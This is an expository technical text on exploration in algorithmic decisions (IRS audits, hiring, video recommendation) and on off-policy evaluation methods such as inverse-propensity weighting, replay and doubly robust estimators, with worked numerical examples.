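The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used random audits for exploration. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes its National Research Program, which audits about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns a year, at rates that vary by income class. The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, which is the tax owed but not paid, and to train a model that helps choose targets for its ordinary audits. It does not use results from the targeted audits for either purpose.

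Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and measure the gap. Their proposal, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bands.
3. It draws a band at random, favouring those with higher predictions, and then picks a return at random within the band.
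4. After the audits, it weights each result by one over that return's chance of selection, which gives an unbiased estimate for all taxpayers.

They tested this on random audits from 2006 to 2014, where the result for every return was known. Each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimated tax owed per return, and spread is the standard deviation of that error across repeated runs.

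| Choice of audits | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Upper confidence bound | $42.4m | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| Greedy with a random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The first four methods found similar amounts of tax, within the uncertainty of the test. The greedy method found the most but gave the most biased estimate of what taxpayers owed. Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimates had a much larger spread. For a single year, the greedy method with a random share would usually have given a more accurate estimate, with a typical error of about 10 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased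 method because public agencies often need estimates with a guarantee. Their argument is stronger for an agency that can audit more returns or average over several years, because doing so reduces the spread but may not reduce bias.

The UCB rule chose more people with high incomes for audit without finding more tax. Its bonus was largest where predictions varied most, and Henderson and colleagues suspect that audit results for high incomes are hard to predict even with plenty of data. If so, the rule directed audits at uncertainty that more data could not reduce.

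### Interviews for unusual applicants

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) examines 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. The company therefore had no outcome for most applicants.

The researchers compared the recruiters with two algorithms. Both started from the same model of whether an interview would lead to a hire, trained on applications from 2016 and 2017. One was greedy. The other was a UCB rule that scored an applicant with record x as

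p̂(x) + 1.96 · √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)),

where x̄ is the average record and V describes how much past records varied. The bonus is large for someone whose record differs from the average in ways that are rare in the data. Each algorithm chose from applications received between January 2018 and April 2019, adding new outcomes to its data after every 100 applicants.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Interviews leading to a hire |
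|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Upper confidence bound | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms chose candidates who were much more likely to be hired, so the gain came from better prediction rather than exploration. Exploration mainly changed who got interviews, and its effect on quality is less clear. The UCB rule had the lower hiring rate in the table, but among people the company actually interviewed, those ranked in the top quarter only by UCB did slightly better than those ranked there only by the greedy algorithm.

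The algorithms did not choose any real interviews, so their hiring rates are estimates from interviewed applicants with similar records. Each algorithm could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also selected. Li and colleagues argue that recruiters' unrecorded reasons for selecting people were unimportant, since recruiters saw little beyond the recorded information and stricter recruiters did not choose better candidates. The measure of quality is the company's own hiring decision, so it would include any bias among the interviewers. The larger share of Black and Hispanic interviewees might not last, because a group's bonus shrinks as the algorithm learns about the group, and the group's share then depends on how its members did in interviews.

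### Giving new videos a chance

Recommendation companies can explore on their live systems, but ordinary tests tend to miss the benefits. If a site explores for half its users and a new video becomes popular as a result, the other half will see that video too, which hides the benefit of exploring. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore divided both the users and the videos of a short-video platform into separate groups. The paper does not name the platform, which serves billions of people, but its authors work at Google, which owns YouTube.

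In one group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost this help and had to compete normally. In this group, 119 per cent more videos gained over 100 further positive responses within a week, without help, than in the group that had no reserved slots. Over three months, about 50 per cent more passed each of several higher thresholds, from 10,000 to 10 million, so exploration did more than briefly promote minor videos.

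Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks to test whether viewers benefit from a larger selection. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop grew over time. This supports the argument only indirectly, because losing videos at random is different from never discovering new ones.

A third experiment tested exploration on users directly. For six weeks, a version of Thompson sampling ranked videos for 0.3 per cent of traffic, replacing each predicted chance of completion with a random draw around it. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1 to 3 per cent, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose, so modest exploration seems to have helped the people exposed to it here. The researchers suggest that this happened because people found new interests and because viewers of short videos like fresh ones.

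### Designing the log in advance

A company may explore mainly to evaluate a new policy later. In their 2026 paper, Douglas and colleagues ask which logging policy makes that estimate most precise. If the company knows nothing about the target policy or the rewards, choosing every action with equal probability minimises the worst possible error. If it knows the target policy π and the chance μ(a, x) that each action succeeds, the best propensities are

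π₀(a | x) ∝ π(a | x) · √μ(a, x).

The first factor focuses data collection on actions the target policy would take. The second focuses it on actions that often succeed, because a success on a rarely chosen action gets a large weight and makes the estimate unstable.

Suppose users play recommendation A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time, and the target policy recommends A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9. The formula gives A a propensity of 0.25 and B 0.75. Users then play 30 per cent of the recommendations during data collection, compared with 18 per cent under the target policy. The company would also need about a third more data to get an equally precise estimate by running the target policy directly.

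The benefit can be much larger when there are many actions. In a simulation with 10,000 items, the target policy chose among the ten best. A log of 1,000 recommendations, concentrated on the ten items that looked best from noisy estimates, gave about as accurate an estimate as 100,000 recommendations spread evenly. But such a narrow log has no data on items outside the ten, which can bias the estimate if the target policy would choose them. A company that expects to compare several policies needs a log that covers the actions any of them might take.

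### When greedy choice is enough

Some researchers argue that standard methods explore more than they need to. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved that a greedy rule, which always picks the action that currently looks best, can learn at the best possible rate when there are two actions and the cases are varied enough. For example, a doctor might choose between two treatments using a model that starts out wrong. If patients differ enough, the model will still recommend each treatment to some of them, and the results will correct it.

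The exact condition, covariate diversity, is that for every direction u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[x xᵀ · 1{xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least some fixed positive number. Here 1{·} is 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Wherever the model draws a line through the origin to divide the cases between two actions, each side must contain cases that vary in every feature.

The condition rules out models with an intercept, a baseline that is the same for everyone. Lenders' scorecards usually have one, and if the estimate of the intercept is too pessimistic, the lender may decline everyone in a group, regardless of their other features. Without the condition, a greedy rule still sometimes succeeds, but the user cannot know beforehand whether it will. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy, keeps checking whether the data for each action are varied enough,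 and begins to explore only if they are not.

They support their view with a comparison by Bietti and colleagues in which a greedy rule beat many exploring methods on more than 400 of 524 datasets. The greedy rule also found the most tax in the IRS simulation, but its estimate of what taxpayers owed was 16 per cent off. A system can therefore choose well without exploring and still give a misleading picture of the cases it passes over.

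### Who bears the cost

How exploration affects people depends on which decision reveals the outcome. To learn how defendants behave when free, a court would have to release some people it would otherwise detain. Detaining defendants at random would be indefensible and would not provide this information. Lenders and employers, too, would have to approve or hire some applicants they would otherwise reject. In medicine, exploration may harm patients, because learning how they fare without an effective treatment means withholding it. Bastani and colleagues note that giving a patient anything but the treatment that seems best may be unethical. A trial is easier to justify when doctors do not know which treatment is better.

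Random leniency frees some defendants, but it can still hurt the victims of any new crimes they commit, who never agreed to the risk. A court could limit the lottery to defendants close to its usual cutoff and exclude those accused of violence, but it would then learn nothing about the defendants it excluded. Similar defendants already get different outcomes because judges are assigned by chance. This weakens the objection that a lottery is arbitrary, though it does not answer the objection about victims.

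A loan can also harm the borrower. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* describes an experiment in the Philippines that used credit scoring to assign small loans at random among 1,601 people, at an annual interest rate of about 60 per cent. After 11 to 22 months, people in the group offered loans had fewer business activities and employees than the others, and slightly lower subjective well-being. In the example of 800 random loans, the lender loses $32,000 and 160 borrowers end up with a default on their records.

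Consent is easiest to get for loans, because the lender can say on the application form that it makes some decisions by lottery, and applicants can refuse an offer. Telling borrowers that the model expected them to default would make their consent better informed, but it might also change how they repay. Taxpayers cannot refuse an audit, and more than half of the random audits in the IRS data found less than $200. The case for random audits rests on their public benefit and on sharing the burden by chance.

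Refusing to explore also harms people whom the model wrongly rejects. They cannot consent to that either, and the lender has no record of its mistake. A lender could reduce the risk to itself and to borrowers by offering smaller loans in the lottery, but it would then learn how people repay small loans, and they might not repay loans of the usual size as reliably.

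## Off-policy evaluation by reweighting logged decisions

A company can reuse the log from its exploration each time its engineers propose a new policy, to estimate what that policy would have earned if it had made the logged decisions. A live test could also measure this, but Bottou and colleagues point out that it requires a complete working version of the new system and typically takes a couple of months.

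An engineer can test a new image classifier on saved photographs with known labels, because the correct label doesn't depend on what the classifier predicts. A log of decisions doesn't work as a test set in this way, because it only contains the outcomes of the decisions that were made. A news site's log, for example, records how each visitor responded to the story the site showed, but not how they would have responded to a different one.

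### A sports story on a news site

Suppose a news site receives 10,000 visits, half from sports fans and half from other people. On each visit, the software randomly chooses a sports story or a local story for the top of the page, showing the sports story to 90 per cent of fans and 10 per cent of others. Fans who see the sports story click on it 10 per cent of the time, and others who see it click 2 per cent of the time. An editor wants to know what the click rate would be if the site showed the sports story to everyone.

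| Visitors | Visits | Saw the story | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 5,000 | 4,500 | 450 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 500 |
| Others | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 460 | | 600 |

Of the 5,000 visitors who saw the story, 460 (9.2 per cent) clicked. But nine in ten of the 5,000 were fans. If everyone saw the story, 500 fans and 100 others would click, a rate of 6 per cent.

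Reweighting corrects for the mix of visitors. Each fan who saw the story counts as 1.11 fans, and each other visitor who saw it counts as ten such visitors. The weighted total is 600 clicks in 10,000 visits, which gives the editor the correct click rate of 6 per cent without showing the story to anyone else.

### The estimator and its proof

As before, entry i of the log records a case xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ, π₀ is the logging policy, and π is the target policy. The inverse-propensity estimator of the target policy's value is

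V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ).

The weight wᵢ is the target policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it. In the example, the target policy always shows the sports story, so visitors who saw that story get a weight of one over the propensity, and those who saw the local story get a weight of zero. The earlier calculation for a lender that considered approving everybody uses the same formula.

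An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the logs that might have arisen equals the true value. Let p(x) be the share of cases with record x. For a single entry,

E[wr] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · E[r(a) | x]

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · E[r(a) | x] = V(π).

The logging policy determines how often each action enters the log, and the analyst divides by the same probability, so the two cancel. Every entry therefore has expected value V(π), and so does the average of n entries. The proof needs no theory of why people click, but it does rest on four premises:

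- **Correct propensities.** Suppose the log gives a propensity of 10 per cent for visitors who aren't fans, but a software fault halved the true figure. Only 250 of them see the story, five click, and the estimate falls to 5.5 per cent.
- **Overlap.** The analyst cannot divide by a propensity of zero, and an action that the site never took has no entries to weight.
- **No unobserved confounder.** Visitors who got an action must respond as other visitors with the same record would. A random draw by software ensures this, but the loan officer's unrecorded impressions in the earlier example broke it.
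- **No effect of one decision on another case.** If fans tire of a story after seeing it several times, their response depends on earlier decisions as well as the current one.

Analysts can partly check the first two premises by averaging the weights. If both premises hold, the average over a long log is 1. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses this fact to detect unreliable estimates. With the software fault, the average is 0.75. This check does not detect hidden confounders or effects between cases.

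The method comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) showed how to estimate a total when some units are more likely to be selected than others. The estimator divides each sampled value by its unit's probability of selection and adds up the results. Survey designers can choose those probabilities to make the estimate precise, but website operators usually choose propensities to get clicks, which can leave later analysts with very uneven weights.

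### The cost of large weights

With 10,000 logged visits, the estimate of 6 per cent has a standard error of about 0.39 percentage points. Showing the story directly to 10,000 visitors would give a standard error of 0.24 points, which would take about 27,000 logged visits to match. Much of the uncertainty comes from the ten clicks by people who aren't fans, because each counts ten times. Five more such clicks would raise the estimate to 6.5 per cent. If the site had shown the story to only 1 per cent of people who aren't fans, each of their clicks would count 100 times, and the standard error would be about 1 point.

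One remedy is to cap the weights, replacing wᵢ with the smaller of wᵢ and some limit M. With a limit of 5, clicks by people who aren't fans count five times instead of ten. The weighted total falls to 550 clicks, and the estimate to 5.5 per cent. Capping makes the estimate steadier but wrong on average. The table shows the overall effect on typical error (the root mean square, which includes bias), in percentage points. It also includes self-normalising, another remedy.

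| Method | Average estimate | Typical error, 10,000 visits | Typical error, 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 6.0% | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Plain reweighting | 6.0% | 0.39 | 1.23 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 5.5% | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| Self-normalised | 6.0% | 0.40 | 1.25 |

Capping helps here if the log has fewer than about 3,000 visits and hurts if it has more. In practice the analyst doesn't know the bias and has to choose the cap by judgment.

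Bottou and colleagues handle the bias more openly by setting weights above the limit to zero and calculating how much the discarded entries could have contributed. With a limit of 5, the news site would keep only the fans' clicks, which give an estimated click rate of 5 per cent. The remaining weights average 0.5, so half of the target policy's decisions are unmeasured. Visitors in that half might never click or always click, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent. Sampling error widens this range at both ends. The company can reduce sampling error by collecting more data in the same way, but if the discarded entries are the larger problem, it needs to change the logging policy.

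Self-normalising divides by the total weight instead of the number of entries:

V̂(π) = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Suppose that, by chance, 520 visitors who aren't fans see the story instead of 500, and ten still click. Plain reweighting then estimates that 6 per cent of all visitors would click and 96 per cent would not, a total of 102 per cent. The weights average 1.02, and dividing both estimates by 1.02 gives 5.9 and 94.1 per cent. This correction introduces a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

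The effect of self-normalising depends on the outcome. It slightly increases the error in the estimated share of visitors who click, as the table shows, but reduces the standard error for the share who don't click from 2.1 points to 0.4. Plain reweighting does badly on the second outcome because nearly every entry has a reward of 1, so random variation in the weights directly affects the estimate.

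Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, analyse an alternative that subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V̂(π) = β + (1/n) Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β).

In large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the target policy's true value. The best choice is β = Cov(w, wr) / Var(w), and Jeunen and Gupta prove that, with enough data, this is at least as accurate as self-normalising. For the news site, the best β is about 0.02, which reduces the standard error only from 0.390 to 0.387 points. The gain can be larger when the two policies differ more. Other estimators subtract a separate prediction for each case, which requires a model of the outcomes.

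### Warning signs and how they fail

The effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is a common summary of how uneven the weights are. It equals m if m entries have equal weights and the rest have zero weight. For the news site it is 1,800, although 5,000 visitors saw the story. This is a rough guide because it ignores the rewards. The visitors with large weights seldom click, so the site's estimate is as precise as a direct test of about 3,700 visits.

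A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound. Suppose the site shows the story to one in 10,000 of the visitors who aren't fans. There is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 5,000 sees it. Everyone in the log who saw the story is then a fan with the same weight, and the effective sample size is 4,500, which is high. Plain reweighting gives 5 per cent, and self-normalising gives 10 per cent, which is the fans' own click rate. The problem is visible only in the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1. Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalising for this reason when the logging policy has explored some cases poorly.

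Large weights are especially dangerous when an algorithm searches many policies for the one with the best estimate. Suppose one of 100 actions earns a reward of 2 in each case and all the others earn 1. The logging policy picks actions uniformly at random, and no two cases in the log are alike. A policy that chooses the logged action in every case has a weight of 100 on every entry, so its estimated reward is at least 100 per decision, although no policy can earn more than 2. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. Self-normalising keeps the estimate between 1 and 2 by making it a weighted average of the logged rewards.

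### Logs without randomness

Now suppose the site follows a strict rule and shows the sports story to every fan and nobody else. Its log contains 500 clicks from 5,000 fans. Reweighting gives 500 in 10,000, or 5 per cent, because it implicitly counts the missing responses as zero. Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the general size of this error when rewards are never negative:

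E[Σ π(a | x) · E[r(a) | x]], where the sum covers actions with π₀(a | x) = 0.

Here it is half of 2 per cent, or 1 point, but the site can calculate that only if it already knows how often non-fans would click. If their rate were 20 per cent instead of 2, showing the story to everyone would get a click rate of 15 per cent instead of 6, and the log would be the same.

A log made by a strict rule can still support estimates for policies that would have made the same decisions. For other policies, the analyst has to make an assumption about the missing responses, for instance that people who fall just short of counting as fans behave like fans. Randomness elsewhere in the system doesn't supply those responses. If a site chose at random between two sports stories but showed them only to fans, its log would have no data on how other visitors respond to them.

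### Replaying Yahoo's front page

In 2009 Yahoo collected logs with the necessary randomness. Editors kept a pool of news articles for the most prominent panel on the company's front page, and for a small random share of traffic the software picked the featured article uniformly at random. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used this traffic to compare algorithms that learn from clicks as they go.

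Such algorithms are hard to evaluate by reweighting. What they show the thousandth visitor depends on how the previous 999 responded, so the weight would have to cover the whole history. The researchers used a method called replay instead:

1. Take the next visit from the random log and give the algorithm the visitor's features and the list of available articles.
2. If the algorithm picks the article that the site really showed, keep the visit, record whether the visitor clicked, and let the algorithm learn from the result.
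3. If it picks a different article, discard the visit and leave the algorithm as it was.
4. Continue through the log, then report the click rate among the visits kept.

When the logged article was picked uniformly at random from K articles, it has a 1 in K chance of matching the algorithm's choice, whatever that choice or the visitor's features. The matching visits, which are the only ones replay keeps, are therefore a fair sample of all visits. On an unlimited log of independent visits, every possible history is provably as likely in replay as it would be live. For a fixed policy without randomness, replay gives the same estimate as the self-normalised estimator, because matching visits have weight K and all others have weight 0.

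"A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation" introduced LinUCB, an upper confidence bound rule that used visitors' features, such as age, location and past reading. The paper tuned LinUCB and the algorithms it was compared with on about 4.7 million visits from one day, then evaluated them on about 36 million from the following week. LinUCB's estimated click rate was 12.5 per cent higher than that of an ε-greedy rule that ignored those features. An ε-greedy rule with the same features gained 10.8 per cent, so most of the improvement came from personalisation rather than from LinUCB's more elaborate exploration.

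*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), a companion paper, tested replay against live results. It used a log of about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009, with articles chosen at random from a pool of about 20. Over the same days, another group of visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. Replaying that policy on the random log gave click rates very close to the live ones on each day. The researchers first had to count one person's repeated views of an article as a single view, because people who had already seen it were probably less likely to click.

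The agreement was looser for algorithms that learn. Yahoo sometimes forced an article onto the page for business reasons that the log did not record, so live and replayed click rates differed by amounts that varied daily. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the ratio of replayed to live click rates was the same for different algorithms. The ratios for two simple algorithms rose and fell together with a slope of 1.02, while the slope between one of these and a more personalised algorithm was 1.11. The evidence is strong for fixed policies and adequate for finding large differences between learning algorithms, but a mismatch of 11 per cent would matter when two algorithms differ by only 10 per cent.

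Replay also discards most of the log. With 20 articles, 40 million visits yield about two million matches. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) describes a consequence it calls time acceleration. News articles stay active for a few hours to two days, and interest in them fades. If replay keeps one visit in 20, an algorithm gets only 72 minutes' worth of traffic from an article's full day on the site. Algorithms that need more data to learn therefore score worse in replay than they would live. The paper suggests that this is why a rule that ignored visitors' features won a contest judged by replay on Yahoo data.

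### Reserve prices on Bing

Bottou and colleagues applied reweighting to a numerical decision instead of a choice from a list. On Bing, an advertisement needed a minimum score, the reserve, to appear above the search results. They wanted to know how raising or lowering the reserve would affect revenue and the number of advertisements and clicks.

An experiment on part of Bing's traffic multiplied the ad reserves on each page by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 on 95 per cent of pages. It collected 22 million result pages over five weeks. To estimate the effect of a different average multiplier, the analysis weighted each page by how likely its multiplier was under the new distribution compared with the old one.

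They checked the method on a second, equally large share of traffic, where they had actually cut the reserves by about 18 per cent. The estimates closely matched the measurements. Compared with ordinary traffic, randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements above the search results, with no significant change in clicks or revenue per page.

The estimates became much less certain for reserves far from those tried. With these multipliers, evaluating an 18 per cent cut leaves an effective sample of about 65 per cent of the pages, while evaluating a 50 per cent cut leaves about 0.5 per cent.

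Users respond to the advertisements they see, not to the multiplier, and many multipliers produce the same page. The researchers therefore weighted clicks by comparing how likely the two policies were to produce the displayed set of advertisements, instead of the multiplier. This gave accurate estimates over a wider range of reserves from the same data. For systems with many possible actions, Chandak and colleagues similarly compare the probabilities of an action's features instead of the action itself. This reduces variance, but the estimate is unbiased only if the features include everything about the action that affects the reward.

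Bottou and colleagues deliberately excluded slower effects from the Bing study. They randomised page views without regard to who was searching, so one person could see more advertisements on one page and fewer on the next. The results therefore show how people respond to a single page, but not whether users would leave, or advertisers would change their bids, if Bing lowered its reserves permanently.

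### Long sequences of decisions

The news site and Bing both treat each page view as a separate case. Sometimes a single outcome depends on many decisions, for example when a teaching program chooses 20 exercises for a pupil who then takes a test. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the weight is also a product:

w = Π π(aₜ | xₜ) / π₀(aₜ | xₜ), for t = 1 to 20,

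where xₜ includes everything on record before step t.

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two exercises by tossing a coin, and the target policy follows a fixed rule. Each matching choice has a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2. A pupil whose 20 exercises all match has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and every other pupil has a weight of zero. In a log of a million pupils, there is a 39 per cent chance that nobody matches. If only one pupil matches, the estimate depends entirely on that pupil's test result.

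Smaller policy changes are easier to evaluate. If the target policy picks its preferred exercise 60 per cent of the time at each step, the effective sample is about 46 per cent of the pupils. At 90 per cent, the effective sample falls to about one pupil in 20,000.

Outcomes recorded along the way help because later decisions cannot affect them, so the result of the third exercise needs a weight for only the first three choices. An analyst can shorten the product further by assuming that older choices no longer matter, but if they do, the estimate is biased. Treating every visit to a site as a separate case is the strongest form of this assumption. Ranked lists raise a similar difficulty within a single page, because every possible order of the results is a different action.

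## Doubly robust estimates and the limits of off-policy evaluation

Reweighting needs no theory of why people click. The direct method relies entirely on one. An analyst fits a model to the log that predicts the average reward of each action in each case, written q̂(x, a), and averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ q̂(xᵢ, π), where q̂(x, π) = Σₐ π(a | x) · q̂(x, a).

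On the news site, 10 per cent of fans and 2 per cent of other visitors would click on the sports story, so showing it to everyone would get a click rate of 6 per cent. If the outcome model predicts 12 and 3 per cent instead, the direct method gives 7.5 per cent. This estimate varies little from one log to the next, because no visit has a large weight, but it is too high every time. More data will not correct this if the model is too simple to fit the pattern. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) adds that analysts typically fit the model without reference to the target policy, so the model may be least accurate for the actions the target policy favours.

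### Adding the reweighted errors

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method's answer and uses the log to measure how far off it is. It takes the difference between each recorded reward and its prediction, and multiplies it by the weight wᵢ that reweighting would use:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [q̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ))].

| Visitors | Saw the story | Predicted clicks | Actual clicks | Error | Weight | Weighted error |
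|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 4,500 | 540 | 450 | −90 | 1.11 | −100 |
| Others | 500 | 15 | 10 | −5 | 10 | −50 |

The weighted errors add up to −150 clicks in 10,000 visits, or −1.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 7.5 to 6 per cent.

If the propensities are right, the average weighted error equals the true value minus the model's prediction, by the same proof as for reweighting. Adding this average to the prediction cancels the model's mistake, however large. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero for each kind of visitor, so even wrong weights give an average of zero. In the earlier example of the software fault, only 250 of the other visitors saw the story, five of them clicked, and reweighting gave 5.5 per cent. A model that correctly predicts 2 per cent for these visitors expects five clicks, so its errors for them sum to zero and the estimate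 stays at 6 per cent.

In practice both parts are usually somewhat wrong. Dudík and colleagues prove that the bias is then

E[Σₐ π(a | x) · (1 − π₀(a | x)/π̂₀(a | x)) · (q̂(x, a) − q(x, a))],

where π̂₀ is the propensity the analyst uses and q is the true average reward. The two errors multiply. If the software fault occurs and the model predicts 12 and 3 per cent, the doubly robust estimate is 6.25 per cent. Its error of 0.25 points is smaller than the direct method's 1.5 or reweighting's 0.5. But if the model had predicted 6 per cent for the visitors who aren't fans, the error would be a full point, so a bad enough outcome model can make reweighting worse.

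The gain in precision depends on how well the record predicts the reward. On the news site, even a perfect model of click rates makes the estimate hardly more precise than plain reweighting, because only two in every hundred visitors click and the model cannot predict which ones. If the goal is to estimate the share of visitors who don't click, the model improves precision about as much as self-normalising did.

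Dudík and colleagues tested doubly robust estimation on nine public classification datasets with known correct answers. For each example, they kept the result of one randomly chosen answer and hid the rest, then estimated a classifier's error rate from the kept results. The direct method was badly biased, and the doubly robust estimates had smaller typical errors than reweighting. These datasets suit doubly robust estimation because the features largely determine the right answer, as they do for handwritten digits.

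### Limiting the largest corrections

Errors for visitors who aren't fans still count ten times in this calculation. The switching estimator applies the correction only where the weight is below a threshold and uses the outcome model alone elsewhere. With a threshold of 5, the news site would correct only the predictions for fans, and the estimate would be 6.5 per cent. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) reduces large weights smoothly instead. In one version, a weight w becomes λw/(w² + λ). If λ is 100, a weight of 10 becomes 5, a weight of 1.11 hardly changes, and the estimate is about 6.3 per cent.

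Both methods reduce variance but introduce some bias. They also assume that the outcome model is nearly right wherever the weights are large, which is where there is the least data to check it. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) notes that the switching estimator's performance depends heavily on the threshold.

### A test on a fashion retailer's log

Checking an off-policy estimate requires a log from one policy and the actual results of another, preferably from the same period. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) published such data from ZOZOTOWN, a large Japanese fashion site, in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*. For a week in November 2019, each time the site recommended items, it randomly used either a policy that picked them uniformly at random or one that used Thompson sampling. In the campaign covering all kinds of item, users clicked on 0.35 per cent of the random recommendations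 and 0.50 per cent of those from Thompson sampling. For men's items, the rates were 0.51 and 0.67 per cent.

The researchers estimated the random policy's click rate from the Thompson sampling log and compared the estimate with the actual rate. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for two log sizes.

| Method | All items, 10,000 records | All items, 300,000 | Men's items, 10,000 | Men's items, 300,000 |
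|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.080 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.077 |
| Reweighting | 0.190 | 0.049 | 0.368 | 0.079 |
| Self-normalised | 0.164 | 0.051 | 0.366 | 0.064 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 | 0.375 | 0.061 |
| Doubly robust with shrinkage | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.373 | 0.046 |

The two policies' click rates differ by about 0.15 percentage points. With 300,000 records, the doubly robust estimate for all items is typically off by a third of that difference, or a fifth with shrinkage. That is accurate enough to tell these policies apart, but not to detect a small improvement. With 10,000 records of men's items, every method's typical error is at least about twice the difference between the policies.

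The best method also changes with the amount of data. For men's items, the direct method has the smallest error with 10,000 records, and shrinkage has the smallest with 300,000. A company that needs an off-policy estimate has no live result to check the methods against. Saito and colleagues tried an automatic procedure for choosing λ from the log alone. It chose the best setting when they used the random log to evaluate Thompson sampling. When they used the Thompson sampling log to evaluate the random policy, the typical error was 32 per cent higher than with the best setting.

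These data cover one retailer and two policies, and the analysis assumes that a click on one item doesn't depend on the items beside it. Still, the results agree with the earlier comparisons at Yahoo and Bing. Off-policy estimates from large logs can come close to live results when the software has recorded its own propensities and the outcome is an immediate click.

Many companies care about outcomes that are slow to appear. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, discuss marketing messages at Thumbtack, an American online marketplace, where a purchase or booking may follow only weeks after a message. Companies therefore often train on a faster measure, such as whether the user opened the message. In one of their simulations, users who scored higher on the fast measure were also more likely to convert (correlation 0.77), but the messages with the highest average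 scores had the lowest conversion rates. A policy that maximised the score chose the worst message and got half as many conversions as random choice. An accurate estimate of the score would have led a company to choose this policy.

Lee and colleagues also warn that a carelessly computed confidence interval can make every candidate look significantly better than the current policy when few log entries match each candidate. If five messages appear equally often in a log, a fixed rule matches only a fifth of the entries, and the sampling error can be larger than any plausible gain. They recommend using off-policy estimates to rule out bad candidates, and treat a good result only as a reason to run a live test.

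### Weighting by features of the action

Suppose the news site picks uniformly at random from 1,000 stories, with 100 on each of ten topics, and the target policy always shows one particular sports story. Only about ten of 10,000 visits match, and each has a weight of 1,000. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, compare the probabilities of an action's features, e, instead of the action itself:

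w(x, e) = p(e | x, π) / p(e | x, π₀).

If the feature is the story's topic, about 1,000 visits match, each with a weight of 10. The logging policy only needs to cover the topics, so the site can evaluate even a sports story it has never shown.

The method adds the assumption that an action affects the reward only through its features. Here, that means a given visitor is equally likely to click on any sports story. If the chosen story would get a 12 per cent click rate and the average sports story gets 6 per cent, the estimate will be 6 per cent. Adding features, such as the author or length, reduces this bias but makes the weights larger. If the features identify each story, the weights are the same as the original ones.

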